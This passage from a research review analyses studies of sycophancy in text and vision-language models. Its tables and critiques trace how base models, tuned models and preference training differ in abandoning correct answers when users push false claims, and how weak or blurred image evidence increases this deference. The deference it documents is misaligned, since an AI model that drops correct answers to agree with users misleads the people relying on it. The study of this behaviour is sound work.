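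- the prompt contains a fabricated earlier reply in which the assistant has already chosen a wrong answer.

Only the first is a false claim by the user. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. They counted a pair of prompts as flipped if the model was right without the cue but chose the cue's answer when the cue was present, and as resisted if it was right both times.

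In four of the five families, the base model had 0.2% to 3.9% as many flipped pairs as the tuned model. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, it had 152% as many. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the susceptibility comes largely from tuning and much less from pretraining.

These percentages compare counts, which can exaggerate a difference in rates. Suppose a base model answers 1,000 neutral questions correctly and flips on 100 of them, while the tuned model answers 8,000 correctly and flips on 2,000. The base model has 5% as many flips. But it flips on 10% of the questions it first answered correctly and the tuned model flips on 25%, so its flip rate is 40% of the tuned model's.

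The base models in the study did answer far fewer questions correctly. Base Llama had 3,173 flipped or resisted pairs and its tuned version 12,686. The paper's appendix lists both kinds of pair for each model and cue, so it's possible to calculate rates by dividing the flipped pairs by the sum of the two:

| Model | Flipped pairs, base and tuned | Base count as share of tuned | Flip rate for all cues, base and tuned | Flip rate for the user's suggestion, base and tuned |
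|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 and 5,953 | 0.2% | 0.3% and 46.9% | 0.5% and 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 and 5,222 | 1.2% | 1.6% and 31.7% | 1.8% and 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 and 5,626 | 1.7% | 6.6% and 49.8% | 8.4% and 36.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 and 7,146 | 3.9% | 7.6% and 64.7% | 7.2% and 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 and 3,677 | 152% | 54.4% and 23.6% | 25.4% and 13.2% |

The gap between the base and tuned models is smaller when measured by flip rate than by number of flips, but it remains. Mistral's base model has 1.7% as many flips as its tuned version and about 13% of its flip rate. Llama's flip rates still differ by more than a hundredfold.

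The tuned models flip 13% to 43% of the time when the cue is a user's suggestion, well below their rates for all cues together. The fabricated earlier reply contributes a lot to the overall rate. It flipped tuned OLMo 2's answers about 99% of the time and accounts for 30% of that model's flips. A base model is not trained to treat an assistant's earlier turn as its own, so this cue is probably a poor measure of how either version treats users.

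Qwen's base model is an exception. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. The base model may have learned assistant-like behavior from that data, though the study can't test this.

### Whether the base models understood the test

The prompt format is a more serious problem than the counts. Gupta and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same text, prepared with the tuned model's tokenizer, so only the weights differed. But that text was laid out for an assistant, a format the base models had never learned to handle. A model that barely follows the format may ignore the user's suggestion along with the rest of the prompt.

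There are signs that this happened. Base models rarely gave a recognisable answer letter when the prompt included an irrelevant argument, so base OLMo 2 produced no usable pairs under this cue and base Llama only 41. Gupta and colleagues also put base OLMo 2's flip rate at 5.3% of the pairs it answered correctly without the cue, lower than the 7.6% in the table. The difference would make sense if the model switched from its correct answer to some third option in about 1,600 more pairs. That would be more than five times as often as it switched to the answer the cue suggested, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

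The missing pairs also affect which questions remain. A base model's flip rate covers only the questions it answered correctly in an unfamiliar format. These may be unusually easy, and the rate would then underestimate the model's deference on questions like those in the tuned model's set.

OLMo 2 is the only family in the study with published intermediate versions, so the researchers could see when the change happened. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised tuning, the largest jump between any two stages. The internal pattern that distinguishes flipped from resisted prompts was also nearly complete by then. A classifier built on it had an AUC of 0.755 at that stage and 0.759 in the final model. This supports the idea that instruction tuning alone can produce deference, but the result covers one model family and pools all the cues, and the 5.3% base rate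 has the problems just described.

### Looking for the signal inside base models

A base model could register a cue without acting on it. Testing for this is awkward, because a classifier needs examples of both flipped and resisted prompts, and most base models hardly ever flipped. Gupta and colleagues got around this by borrowing the tuned model's labels, in four steps:

1. They sorted the cued prompts by whether the tuned model had flipped or resisted.
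2. They ran the same prompts through the base model and recorded its activations at the last token before the answer.
3. They used those activations to build a classifier that separates the two groups, and tested it on a dataset it had not seen.
4. They repeated the procedure on the same questions without the cue.

The last step is to control for question difficulty. The tuned model may just flip on harder questions, and the base model's activations could indicate difficulty even without the cue. Only the improvement in predicting flips when the cue is added can reflect a response to the cue.

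For the user-suggestion cue, the classifier's AUC was 0.70 with the cue present and 0.54 without it, a gap of 0.17 before rounding. The average gap for five of the other cues was 0.03. All these figures are averages over the four model families other than Qwen. Base models therefore seem to represent the user's suggestion in a way that partly predicts where the tuned model will follow it, although base models seldom follow it themselves.

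Gupta and colleagues estimate that tuning makes the signal three to five times stronger. That figure compares the base models' gap over the cue-free control with the tuned models' advantage over random classifiers, which are easier to beat. Measured against the same control of 0.54, the tuned models' AUC of 0.83 for suggestions is an advantage of 0.29, less than twice the base models' 0.17. This correction is rough because the control comes from the base models' activations, but it suggests that tuning builds on a signal that pretraining had already produced, at least for explicit suggestions.

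In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by intervening in the model. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and the researchers looked for the heads that carry a user's opinion. They ran a question with and without a stated wrong answer, then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If this at least partly restored the correct answer, the head was carrying the opinion.

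In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small group of attention heads in the earlier layers responded to the user's opinion, while another group in later layers retrieved the answer whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects before and after tuning (0.117 and 0.118, where 1 would mean that a single head fully restores the answer). The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads averaged 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. Tuning apparently left answer retrieval unchanged and more than doubled the influence of the user's opinion.

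Chen and colleagues avoided the format problem by giving the base model plain text to continue. They also dropped "I believe", since "I" has no fixed referent for a base model, and inserted the sentence "The answer is (B)" before the final prompt "The answer is (". They gave the tuned model the same wording within its usual chat format.

Chen and colleagues' method only uses questions that a model answers correctly and then gets wrong after the false statement, so base Llama must have flipped on enough questions to analyse. In Gupta and colleagues' chat-formatted test, it flipped on only 2 of 412 user suggestions. The difference in format is a likely reason for the gap, but the wording could also contribute, because a language model tends to repeat a phrase it has just seen. Chen and colleagues found that the opinion heads are not the standard heads that copy repeated text, though they checked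 this in the tuned model. They report no flip rate for the base model, so the size of its deference in their format is unknown.

### How far a claim moves the answer

A flip rate depends on both how much a claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately. Their "gap" is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the claimed one before the claim appears, and their "push" is how far the claim lowers those log-odds. In this article's earlier illustration, the gap corresponds to image evidence plus prior, and the push to the weight on the claim. The model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

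Tuning can change both the gap and the push, so the flip rate may fall even when the model gives the claim more weight. Suppose tuning raises the gap from 1 to 4 and the push from 2 to 3. The base model flips and the tuned model doesn't, so comparing flip rates alone would suggest that tuning had removed the deference.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five lineages on four multiple-choice datasets. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, varied who made it and how confidently, and included a control that mentioned an option without endorsing it. They then compared models on questions where the models held their answers with similar firmness. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. Later training changed the size of these effects and made the models hold their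 answers more firmly, but did not change the ranking of sources.

The result was different when the user made the claim in conversation, after the model had answered. When the user only objected, for example with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every tuned model dropped its answer more often than its base model did, whatever its initial confidence. When the user also named another answer, most tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as weakly held ones. This is hard to explain as weighing evidence, because the same claim should overturn weakly held answers more often than firmly held ones. It looks more like a learned rule to change the answer when a user objects.

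Chen and colleagues' work on attention heads also suggests two processes. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same whether the user proposed a wrong answer in the original question or in a second turn. When the user only expressed doubt, four of the ten overlapped, and some of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer.

Pretraining seems to give a model a general tendency to update on claims, and later training adds a habit of backing down when challenged. Most tests of visual sycophancy, including MM-SY, challenge the model in a second turn and name a wrong answer, so they could trigger both tendencies.

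### What preference training adds to supervised tuning

Comparisons that follow one model through every stage can separate supervised tuning from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for three open text-only models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. One test challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the last of which cited sources. Another presented a user with a stated opinion and asked which of two positions the model supported. The first score is the rate at which models abandoned correct answers, and the second is the share of responses that matched the user's opinion:

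| Test | Model | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreement with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

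A third test measured how much models flatter users and avoid criticising them. Base models scored 41% to 53%, and supervised tuning raised this to between 75% and 84%. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine combinations of test and model, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

Their main comparison understates the role of preference training in the opinion test. They report that after supervised training, models scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. But a model choosing at random between two positions would agree with the user half the time, so only the excess over 50% reflects a tendency to agree. For Tülu 3, preference training raised that excess from 34.8 points to 42.0, an increase of about a fifth. The large late rise in OLMo 3 came after preference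 training, in a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify.

The base models abandoned more correct answers than any of the models derived from them, which seems to contradict both Gupta and colleagues and Yao and colleagues. One reason may be that base models are unstable in conversation. A model that continues a dialogue loosely may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's claim, and the test will still count a change from right to wrong. Yang and colleagues removed incoherent outputs, but fluent wrong answers would remain. The rebuttals were also much more persuasive than the bare objection that base models mostly resisted in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

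OLMo 3's official preference stage more than doubled the model's rate of giving way to objections in Blank and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but raised the score by only 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues' test, which uses elaborate rebuttals. Before that stage, the model abandoned about 12% of its correct answers in the first test and 60.5% in the second. Preference training may have made the model more sensitive to simple objections while making little difference to arguments that already persuaded it. On Tülu 3, both studies found that preference training slightly reduced the abandonment of correct answers.

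Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's activations that separates answers agreeing with a user from answers disagreeing, and confirmed that adding or subtracting it changed the model's behaviour. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. In two of the three model families, supervised and preference data activated it about equally on average, but there was far more supervised data. The four datasets that activated it most strongly in each model were all supervised. The researchers call this suggestive but not proof of cause, since data that activate a pattern don't necessarily strengthen it.

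### Vision-language models without a preference stage

Most of the evidence on images comes from Li and colleagues' MM-SY benchmark, in which the user asks the model, in one of three tones, to switch to a wrong answer. The suggestive tone invites the model to consider the alternative, the euphemistic tone politely says that the model's answer may be mistaken, and the strong tone rejects that answer outright and demands a change.

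The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, along with its accuracy on the first question:

| Model | Suggestive | Euphemistic | Strong | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (2.7B) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 38.3% | 72% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 87.0% | 25.7% | 93.7% | 68.8% | 78% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (7B) | 63.9% | 63.7% | 70.3% | 66.0% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 99.4% | 94.6% | 89.7% | 94.6% | 85% |
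| InternVL-1.5 (2B) | 75.6% | 66.8% | 98.1% | 80.2% | 93% |
| InternVL-1.5 (26B) | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 90.6% | 93% |
| InternLM-XC2 (1.8B) | 33.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% | 28.8% | 91% |
| InternLM-XC2 (7B) | 41.9% | 29.7% | 47.9% | 39.8% | 94% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 50.1% | 78.9% | 59.8% | 75% |
| GPT-4V | 30.9% | 30.6% | 56.8% | 39.4% | 89% |

These flip rates are only approximate. The published rates for individual question types all end in .0, .3 or .7, as they would if they were shares of all 150 questions rather than only those the model had answered correctly. The researchers probably wrote the correct first answer into the conversation themselves. If so, about 28% of the questions behind BLIP-2's rate are ones it would have got wrong anyway, and the rates for the least accurate models are the least reliable.

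LLaVA-1.5 had the highest average rate in the table, although neither it nor Vicuna, the language model it was built on, went through RLHF. Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF is not necessary for sycophancy. A model can indeed become extremely deferential without its own preference training, but it could still inherit the behaviour from a model that had such training. Vicuna's developers tuned it on conversations shared by users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. If ChatGPT often apologised and changed its answer in those conversations, Vicuna could have learned to do the same by imitation.

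Li and colleagues compare BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP, which they describe as BLIP-2 with instruction tuning added. InstructBLIP's average rate of deference is 30 points higher. They suggest that instruction tuning might be responsible, perhaps because the model does not distinguish helping the user from agreeing. Supervised examples can also reduce deference, which fell greatly when they retrained LLaVA-1.5 with 1,000 examples added to its tuning data.

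The BLIP comparison is weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

- The tested versions have 2.7 and 7 billion parameters, so they can't share the same language model. The difference may come from the language model's own earlier training and not from instruction tuning with images.
- Larger models deferred more in both pairs that differ mainly in size. The average rose by about 10 points from the small to the large InternVL, and by 11 from the small to the large InternLM-XC2. Size could account for some of the 30-point gap, though two pairs are too few to say how much.
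- InstructBLIP was also more accurate, so the two models would have answered different sets of questions correctly on their own.
- The direction depends on the tone. InstructBLIP deferred much more to suggestive and strong requests, but less to euphemistic ones (25.7%, against 34.7% for BLIP-2). A general tendency to please users should not disappear when the user is polite.

Li and colleagues also suggest that InternLM-XC2 may have deferred less because its training data mixed images and text within the same documents. However, they scored this model by looking for the answer in its written output, and the other open models by which option had the highest probability. A reply that doesn't name an option would count as resistance under the first method but not the second, so some of the difference in deference may be due to scoring.

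A matched pair would remove most of these problems. Some developers release a vision-language model both before and after instruction tuning, as with Llama 3.2 Vision and Idefics2, so the language model, image encoder and size are the same in both versions. A limited literature search found no sycophancy test on such a pair, though that is weak evidence that none exists. Based on the text-only studies, a useful test would give the base model plain text to complete, count flips only among questions each version answers correctly, and measure how far the claim moves the probabilities as well as whether the answer changes. It would also include a neutral second turn to measure how often the base model changes its answer without being challenged.

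## Weak evidence from the image

If a model barely favours its answer, giving a little weight to a user's claim can be enough to change that answer. A model could therefore defer often when a picture provides only weak evidence, even if no stage of its training rewarded agreement.

Pi and colleagues attribute this weakness to a training imbalance, in which a short image phase follows long text pretraining. They hypothesize that this makes the model less confident about images than about text, so a user's opinion changes its answers about images more easily.

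They do not explain how less training leads to lower confidence, but the supervised loss described earlier suggests an explanation, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. Suppose that after brief training on images, a model can identify a shirt's colour 88% of the time, so its best-fitting log-odds for the correct colour are about 2. The same model may interpret the words "a boy wearing a blue shirt" correctly 99.9% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 6.9. A false claim that lowers the log-odds by 3 reverses the answer based on the picture, but leaves the answer based on the words at a probability of about 98%.

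If the hypothesis is right, a model should defer less to the user when the same facts are given as text, and more as image quality drops. Pi and colleagues tested both predictions but did not vary the amount of image training, so their results address how weak the evidence from the image is and only indirectly why it is weak.

### One model, two forms of evidence

The test used yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark with two questions about each image, on whether an object is present, how many there are, where they are and what colour they are. For the text condition, Pi and colleagues replaced each image with a written description that contained the answer, and told the model to assume that it was seeing an image with that description. They asked every question neutrally and then with six kinds of opinion:

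- the user tentatively suggests the correct answer;
- the user tentatively doubts the correct answer;
- the user tentatively suggests the wrong answer;
- the user tentatively doubts the wrong answer;
- the conversation already contains a correct answer from the model, and the user replies that it isn't right and asks again;
- the conversation already contains a wrong answer, and the user replies in the same way.

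Their main measure, listed in the table below as answers changed, is the share of answers that differ from the neutral answer, for better or worse. The table also gives the models' scores, out of 800, when the user suggested the wrong answer. The score counts correct answers and gives extra credit when a model gets both questions about an image right.

| Model | Answers changed, image | Answers changed, description | Score after a wrong suggestion, image | Score after a wrong suggestion, description |
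|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 19.44% | 13.54% | 457 | 780 |
| InternVL2 76B | 13.06% | 0.14% | 440 | 795 |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 15.56% | 5.00% | 342 | 612 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 8.68% | 2.08% | 473 | 720 |
| GPT-4o | 12.36% | 7.50% | 714 | 685 |

All five models changed their answers more often when they had the image than when they had a description of it. The percentages are consistent with 240 questions under six opinions, or 1,440 answers per condition. If so, the larger InternVL2 changed 188 answers with images and 2 with descriptions. Its score fell from 683 to 440 when the user suggested a wrong answer about an image, but stayed at 795 when the model had a description instead.

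GPT-4o is an exception. Its score rose from 677 on neutral questions about an image to 714 when the user suggested a wrong answer. It fell most, to 513, when the user objected to a correct answer about an image, compared with 750 after the same objection with a description. But it also fell to 632 when the user suggested the right answer, which deference would not explain. Some of GPT-4o's changed answers may therefore reflect general instability.

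This design holds preference training fixed because it compares each model with itself, unlike the comparison of BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP. The user's words are also the same, so the difference between 188 changes and 2 can't come from one model having learned to please users when another hadn't.

Preference training could still matter, since it could have produced some of the weight that the model gives to users' claims. A model that gave claims no weight would keep its answers in both conditions. The inference also assumes that a claim has the same weight in both conditions. That could be false if developers trained the model on image conversations in which the user was almost always right, because the model might then learn to trust users more about pictures than about text.

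### What the description changes besides the medium

A description that states the answer also makes the task easier. To answer from a photograph, the model must find the boy, separate his shirt from everything around it and name the colour. The description already gives the colour of the boy's shirt, often in nearly the same words as the question. The two conditions therefore differ in difficulty as well as in medium, and one would expect the description to provide stronger evidence even if the model gave equal weight to images and text.

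The task was harder with the image than with a description. Without a user's opinion, the larger InternVL2 scored 795 out of 800 with the description, which corresponds to a single wrong answer, and 683 with the image. When a model makes more mistakes, a user's opinion can correct more of them, and the share of answers changed includes those corrections. This inflates the gap between the conditions, although many of the changes were harmful, since the score with the image fell from 683 to 440 when an opinion was added.

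A fairer comparison would make the two tasks equally hard, for instance by describing a crowded scene in which several people wear different colours. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, equalised the content in another way, by giving models a passage either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same text. The passage contradicted an answer that the model had given consistently from memory. They counted the model as following the passage only if three separate responses all gave the passage's answer, then computed

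gap = 100 × (rate with image − rate with text) / (rate with image + rate with text)

A positive gap means that the model followed the passage more often as an image than as text. Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each of two datasets, though most of the gaps were small. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +42.9 and followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text, while GPT-5.4 had a gap of +15.3 and followed the image 1.36 times as often. The two LLaVA models had negative gaps on both datasets, and on the second dataset the smaller one followed the image only about half as often as the text.

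These results count against the idea that vision-language models discount anything that comes through the image encoder. They don't show that the models perceive scenes well, since reading a picture of a page is a different task from finding a shirt in a scene. The conflict was also between a passage and the model's memory, with no user involved. Pi and colleagues may therefore have measured mainly a weakness in extracting facts from scenes, perhaps with a general preference for text in some model families.

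Lee and colleagues also presented a text passage and an image passage that contradicted each other. On the first dataset, eight of the 13 models switched from favouring one medium to favouring the other when the order changed. Qwen2.5-VL 7B strongly favoured whichever passage came second, with a gap of −69 when that was the text and +74 when it was the image. A user's claim usually comes after the picture, so its position may account for some of its influence. But position can't explain the gap between images and descriptions, because the user's opinion came after the evidence in both conditions.

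Another objection is that LLaVA-Next still deferred to the user when it had a text description instead of an image. Its score fell from 785 to 612 when the user suggested the wrong answer, even though the description directly contradicted the user. With images, the same suggestion lowered the score by 352 points, so the stronger evidence reduced the loss by about half.

The smaller InternVL2 did even worse with text when the user merely said that a correct answer wasn't right, scoring 313 with images and 128 with descriptions. A score of 128 means the model answered at least two thirds of the questions incorrectly. That kind of opinion alone therefore accounts for roughly four fifths or more of the 195 answers the model changed in the text condition.

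Weak visual evidence can't explain why a model drops an answer it has just read. This looks more like the tendency to back down when challenged that Yao and colleagues found in tuned text-only models. The larger InternVL2 didn't show this tendency with text. After the same objection, it scored 795 with descriptions and 477 with images.

### Making the picture worse

Pi and colleagues also lowered the resolution of the images to a quarter and a sixteenth, on 11 parts of MME. The share of answers changed rose in every model:

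| Model | Full resolution | 1/4 | 1/16 | Share of the neutral score lost to a wrong suggestion, full and lowest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 19.52% | 20.50% | 22.22% | 19% and 17% |
| InternVL2 76B | 11.09% | 11.90% | 12.53% | 25% and 30% |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 18.64% | 21.02% | 22.30% | 53% and 61% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 10.97% | 12.24% | not tested | 32% and 30% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 10.75% | 10.87% | not tested | 35% and 36% |

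The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much a suggested wrong answer alone hurts performance. This effect is the closest match to visual sycophancy in this test.

Changed answers increased, as the hypothesis predicts, but only by 0.12 to 3.66 percentage points. The damage from a wrong suggestion clearly grew in only two of the five models. In the other three it changed by less than 2.5 points, and not always upwards. Some of the rise in changed answers must therefore have come from other opinions, including correct ones that fixed mistakes on the poorer images.

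Lower resolution may also have removed very little information. The larger InternVL2 had the same neutral score at full resolution and at a sixteenth of that, so most of these questions were apparently still easy to answer. If the evidence hardly weakened, the hypothesis predicts only a small effect.

A stronger manipulation produces a much larger one. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, blurred images for Qwen3-VL and paired them with text that supported a different answer. They scored each response by whether it agreed with the image or with the text:

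| Blur | Correct from the image alone | Agreed with the image despite the text | Agreed with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Light | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Medium | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Strong | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

The model abandoned at least 45% of the answers it got right from the image alone when there was no blur, and at least 95% under strong blur. Its accuracy on the image alone fell by only about 20 points over the same range.

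The log-odds illustration explains this difference in steepness. Suppose that blurring cuts the image evidence from 4 to 2 and the text has a weight of 3 against the correct answer. Without the text, the probability of the correct answer falls from 98% to 88%. With the text, it falls from 73% to 27%. An ordinary accuracy test can therefore miss a loss of visual evidence that becomes obvious when something contradicts the image.

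However, even a perfectly calibrated model would defer more to the text as the image became blurrier, because the image would be weaker evidence. The rise in deference shows that the model's reliance on an image depends on its quality. Testing whether the model relies too little on the image would require comparing its choices with the actual reliability of each source. Pan and colleagues' text always supported a wrong answer, but the model had no way to know that.

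Their text was also a passage accompanying the image rather than a user's opinion, so the figures show how quickly models can come to rely on text when visual evidence weakens, not the rate of visual sycophancy. A user's claim might have more or less influence than a passage.

Pi and colleagues infer that low resolution makes models less confident, but they did not measure confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, measured it in two small models under six kinds of photographic damage, without any pressure from users. Severe underexposure cut the accuracy of Qwen2-VL 2B from 99% to 22% and that of SmolVLM from 97% to 42%, but the models' stated confidence and the probabilities they assigned to their answers hardly changed.

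A damaged image can therefore leave a model confidently wrong instead of unsure. A flip rate excludes such cases, but Pi and colleagues' share of changed answers includes them, and there a user can either correct the mistake or leave it in place.

### Uncertainty measured question by question

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, measured uncertainty directly instead of assuming that a worse image produces it. They made simple pictures, such as one of a red square, paired them with text that gave a conflicting colour, and varied how hard each was to interpret. The square might be small and partly hidden among other shapes, and the text might say "blue" outright or say that the square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

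For each question, the researchers gave the model the picture alone and the text alone, and measured the entropy of its answer. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and it grows as the probability spreads over several. They combined the two measurements into a relative uncertainty:

ΔH = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

For example, if the entropy is 0.25 with the image and 0.75 with the text, ΔH is +1 and the model is more certain about the image. A negative value means it is more certain about the text.

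In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. This is the clearest evidence that deference to text depends on how certain the model is about the image, because ΔH varies from question to question within a single model while the model's preference training stays the same.

The models differed in where their curves crossed 50%, which Zhang and colleagues call the balance point. Qwen models reached it at a negative ΔH, so the text had to be considerably easier than the image before they followed it half the time. LLaVA models reached it near or above zero, which indicates no preference or a preference for text. A model therefore has a stable leaning as well as a level of certainty on each question. This leaning is similar to the weight on the claim in the earlier illustration. The curves can't show which stage of training created it.

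The difference between the model families complicates the training-imbalance hypothesis. Qwen's developers also added images to a pretrained language model, yet their models tended to favour images. Starting with a language model doesn't by itself produce a lasting preference for text, although the amount and kind of image training may still matter. As in Pan and colleagues' experiment, the conflicting text was a description, not a user's opinion.

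Entropy may also be a poor guide to uncertainty outside such simple pictures. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, Eldagla and colleagues attributed the models' failure to report contradictions to unresolved uncertainty. But in InternVL2-8B, output entropy didn't separate mismatched reports from matched ones (AUC 0.466, close to chance). The model's attention to the image was slightly lower when the report was wrong (AUC 0.438), but this was a correlation in one model.

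They also compared a classifier on InternVL2-8B's activations with a medical version of CLIP, which only scores how well an image and a text match. On the same test, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.638 and CLIP reached 0.595. InternVL2-8B may therefore contain little information about the conflict beyond a rough measure of similarity, which supports the view that the visual evidence was weak in this case.

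### Comparing models by how well they see

If weak vision causes deference, models with better vision should defer less. In the MM-SY results, accuracy on neutral questions is a poor predictor of how often a model defers. The larger versions of InternVL-1.5 and InternLM-XC2 were about equally accurate but deferred at very different rates. Accuracy measures whether the correct answer ranked first, but not by how much.

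Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, compared models by how closely their image encoders resemble the human visual system. V1, V2 and V3, the first areas of the cortex to process visual input, respond to basic features such as edges and their orientation. The idea is that an encoder that preserves such detail gives the language model a firmer basis for rejecting a false description.

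The researchers measured the resemblance in 12 open models. They ran photographs through each model's image encoder alone and recorded its output. Eight volunteers had viewed the same photographs in an fMRI scanner. For each volunteer, the researchers fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the response at each point in the cortex from the encoder's output. The alignment score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to photographs not used to fit the regression, averaged over a region and then over the volunteers. The "V1–V3" region in the title also includes hV4, a slightly later area.

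Shah and colleagues measured deference by giving each model 6,400 false claims about images and telling it to answer "agree" or "disagree". The claims misidentified objects, misstated their attributes or number, denied their presence, or appealed to an authority. If the model disagreed, a second message applied more pressure. The final agreement rate ranged from 3.7% for SmolVLM-500M to 99.5% for PaliGemma2-10B.

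Across the 12 models, those that aligned more closely with early visual cortex tended to agree less (r = −0.441, 95% confidence interval −0.740 to −0.031). This would account for about a fifth of the variation between models. A permutation test gave p = 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation was weaker for the visual cortex as a whole (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). The strongest result was for claims that an object was absent (r = −0.597, p = 0.040), but it was one of 30 combinations of region and claim type and wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

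Shah and colleagues also point out that the correlation stays negative whichever model they leave out, and treat this as strong support. The 12 recalculations are not independent, since any two share 10 models. They show that no single model creates the trend, but add little evidence that it would appear in another set of models.

The main problem for the question here is that the researchers didn't control for how the models were trained. Most of the 12 models are instruction-tuned, but the BLIP-2 version is not, and the PaliGemma2 version is tuned to write captions. Both agreed with nearly every claim, and they have two of the three lowest alignment scores. They may have produced "agree" because nobody had trained them to judge a statement about an image. Without these two models, the correlation calculated from the published scores weakens from −0.44 to about −0.22.

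Comparisons of similar models also suggest that training matters more than the encoder. Qwen2-VL 2B had a slightly higher alignment score than Qwen2.5-VL 3B (0.362 against 0.340), but it agreed with 73.1% of the false claims, compared with 8.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. When the models rejected a claim at first, added pressure changed Qwen2-VL's answer 69.0% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL's 0.7% of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning explains this difference, but they describe their design as correlational.

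The study also includes no neutral questions, so its rates don't show whether a model gave up something it could see. According to its appendix, the model labelled as an 8-billion-parameter LFM-2 has 450 million parameters, and "Gemma-3-1B" is the 4-billion-parameter version. The two LFM-2 models have identical agreement rates at every stage, which may be a copying error. The result is at most a reason to run the experiment Shah and colleagues propose, which is to train an encoder to align more closely with early visual cortex and see whether the same model then defers less.

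### Images that a model can read but does not follow

Poor perception can't be the whole explanation if a model describes an image correctly on its own and then abandons that description when it sees a false text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this by controlling when the text arrives. In some conditions, the model first wrote a report on the image, and a second call then settled the answer. For abnormal images with a false text, GPT-5.1's scores were:

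| Procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| The model receives the image and the false text together | 7.9% |
| The model reports on the image without seeing the text, and the researchers score the report | 49.7% |
| The model sees the text while it writes the report, and a second call settles the answer | 63.7% |
| The model writes the report without the text, and a second call settles the answer | 84.2% |

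GPT-5.1 could evidently extract much more from these images than it did when it scored 7.9%. The last two conditions are the cleanest comparison because they use the same two calls and differ only in whether the text was present during the report. Hiding the text added 20.5 points, so the false text seems to affect what the model reports seeing as well as how it weighs the report afterwards.

The size of this effect depends on the model tested and on which model wrote the text. Gemini generated the false texts behind these scores, and the ranking of the procedures changed on a subset that GPT-4o rewrote. Some models even did better when they had the text while looking at the image. The texts were external material, not statements by a user.

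These results fit the drop in attention to image tokens that Pi and colleagues measured after a user gave an opinion. If a user's claim has the same effect as these texts, a model that answers a neutral question correctly may not have the same visual evidence available after the user makes a claim.

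## Expectations learned from text

A vision-language model can misreport a clear picture even when nobody has made a false claim about it. If it has learned that bananas are yellow, it may call a blue-painted banana yellow in reply to a neutral question. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, this error occurs when the language prior against the true answer outweighs the image evidence for it.

### Typical answers to neutral questions

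In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, pictures of 91 familiar animals and asked how many legs each animal had. Every animal had one extra leg, so a chicken had three and a puma had five. On average, the models gave the right number 2.1% of the time and the usual number for the species 94.1% of the time. The same models had answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly.

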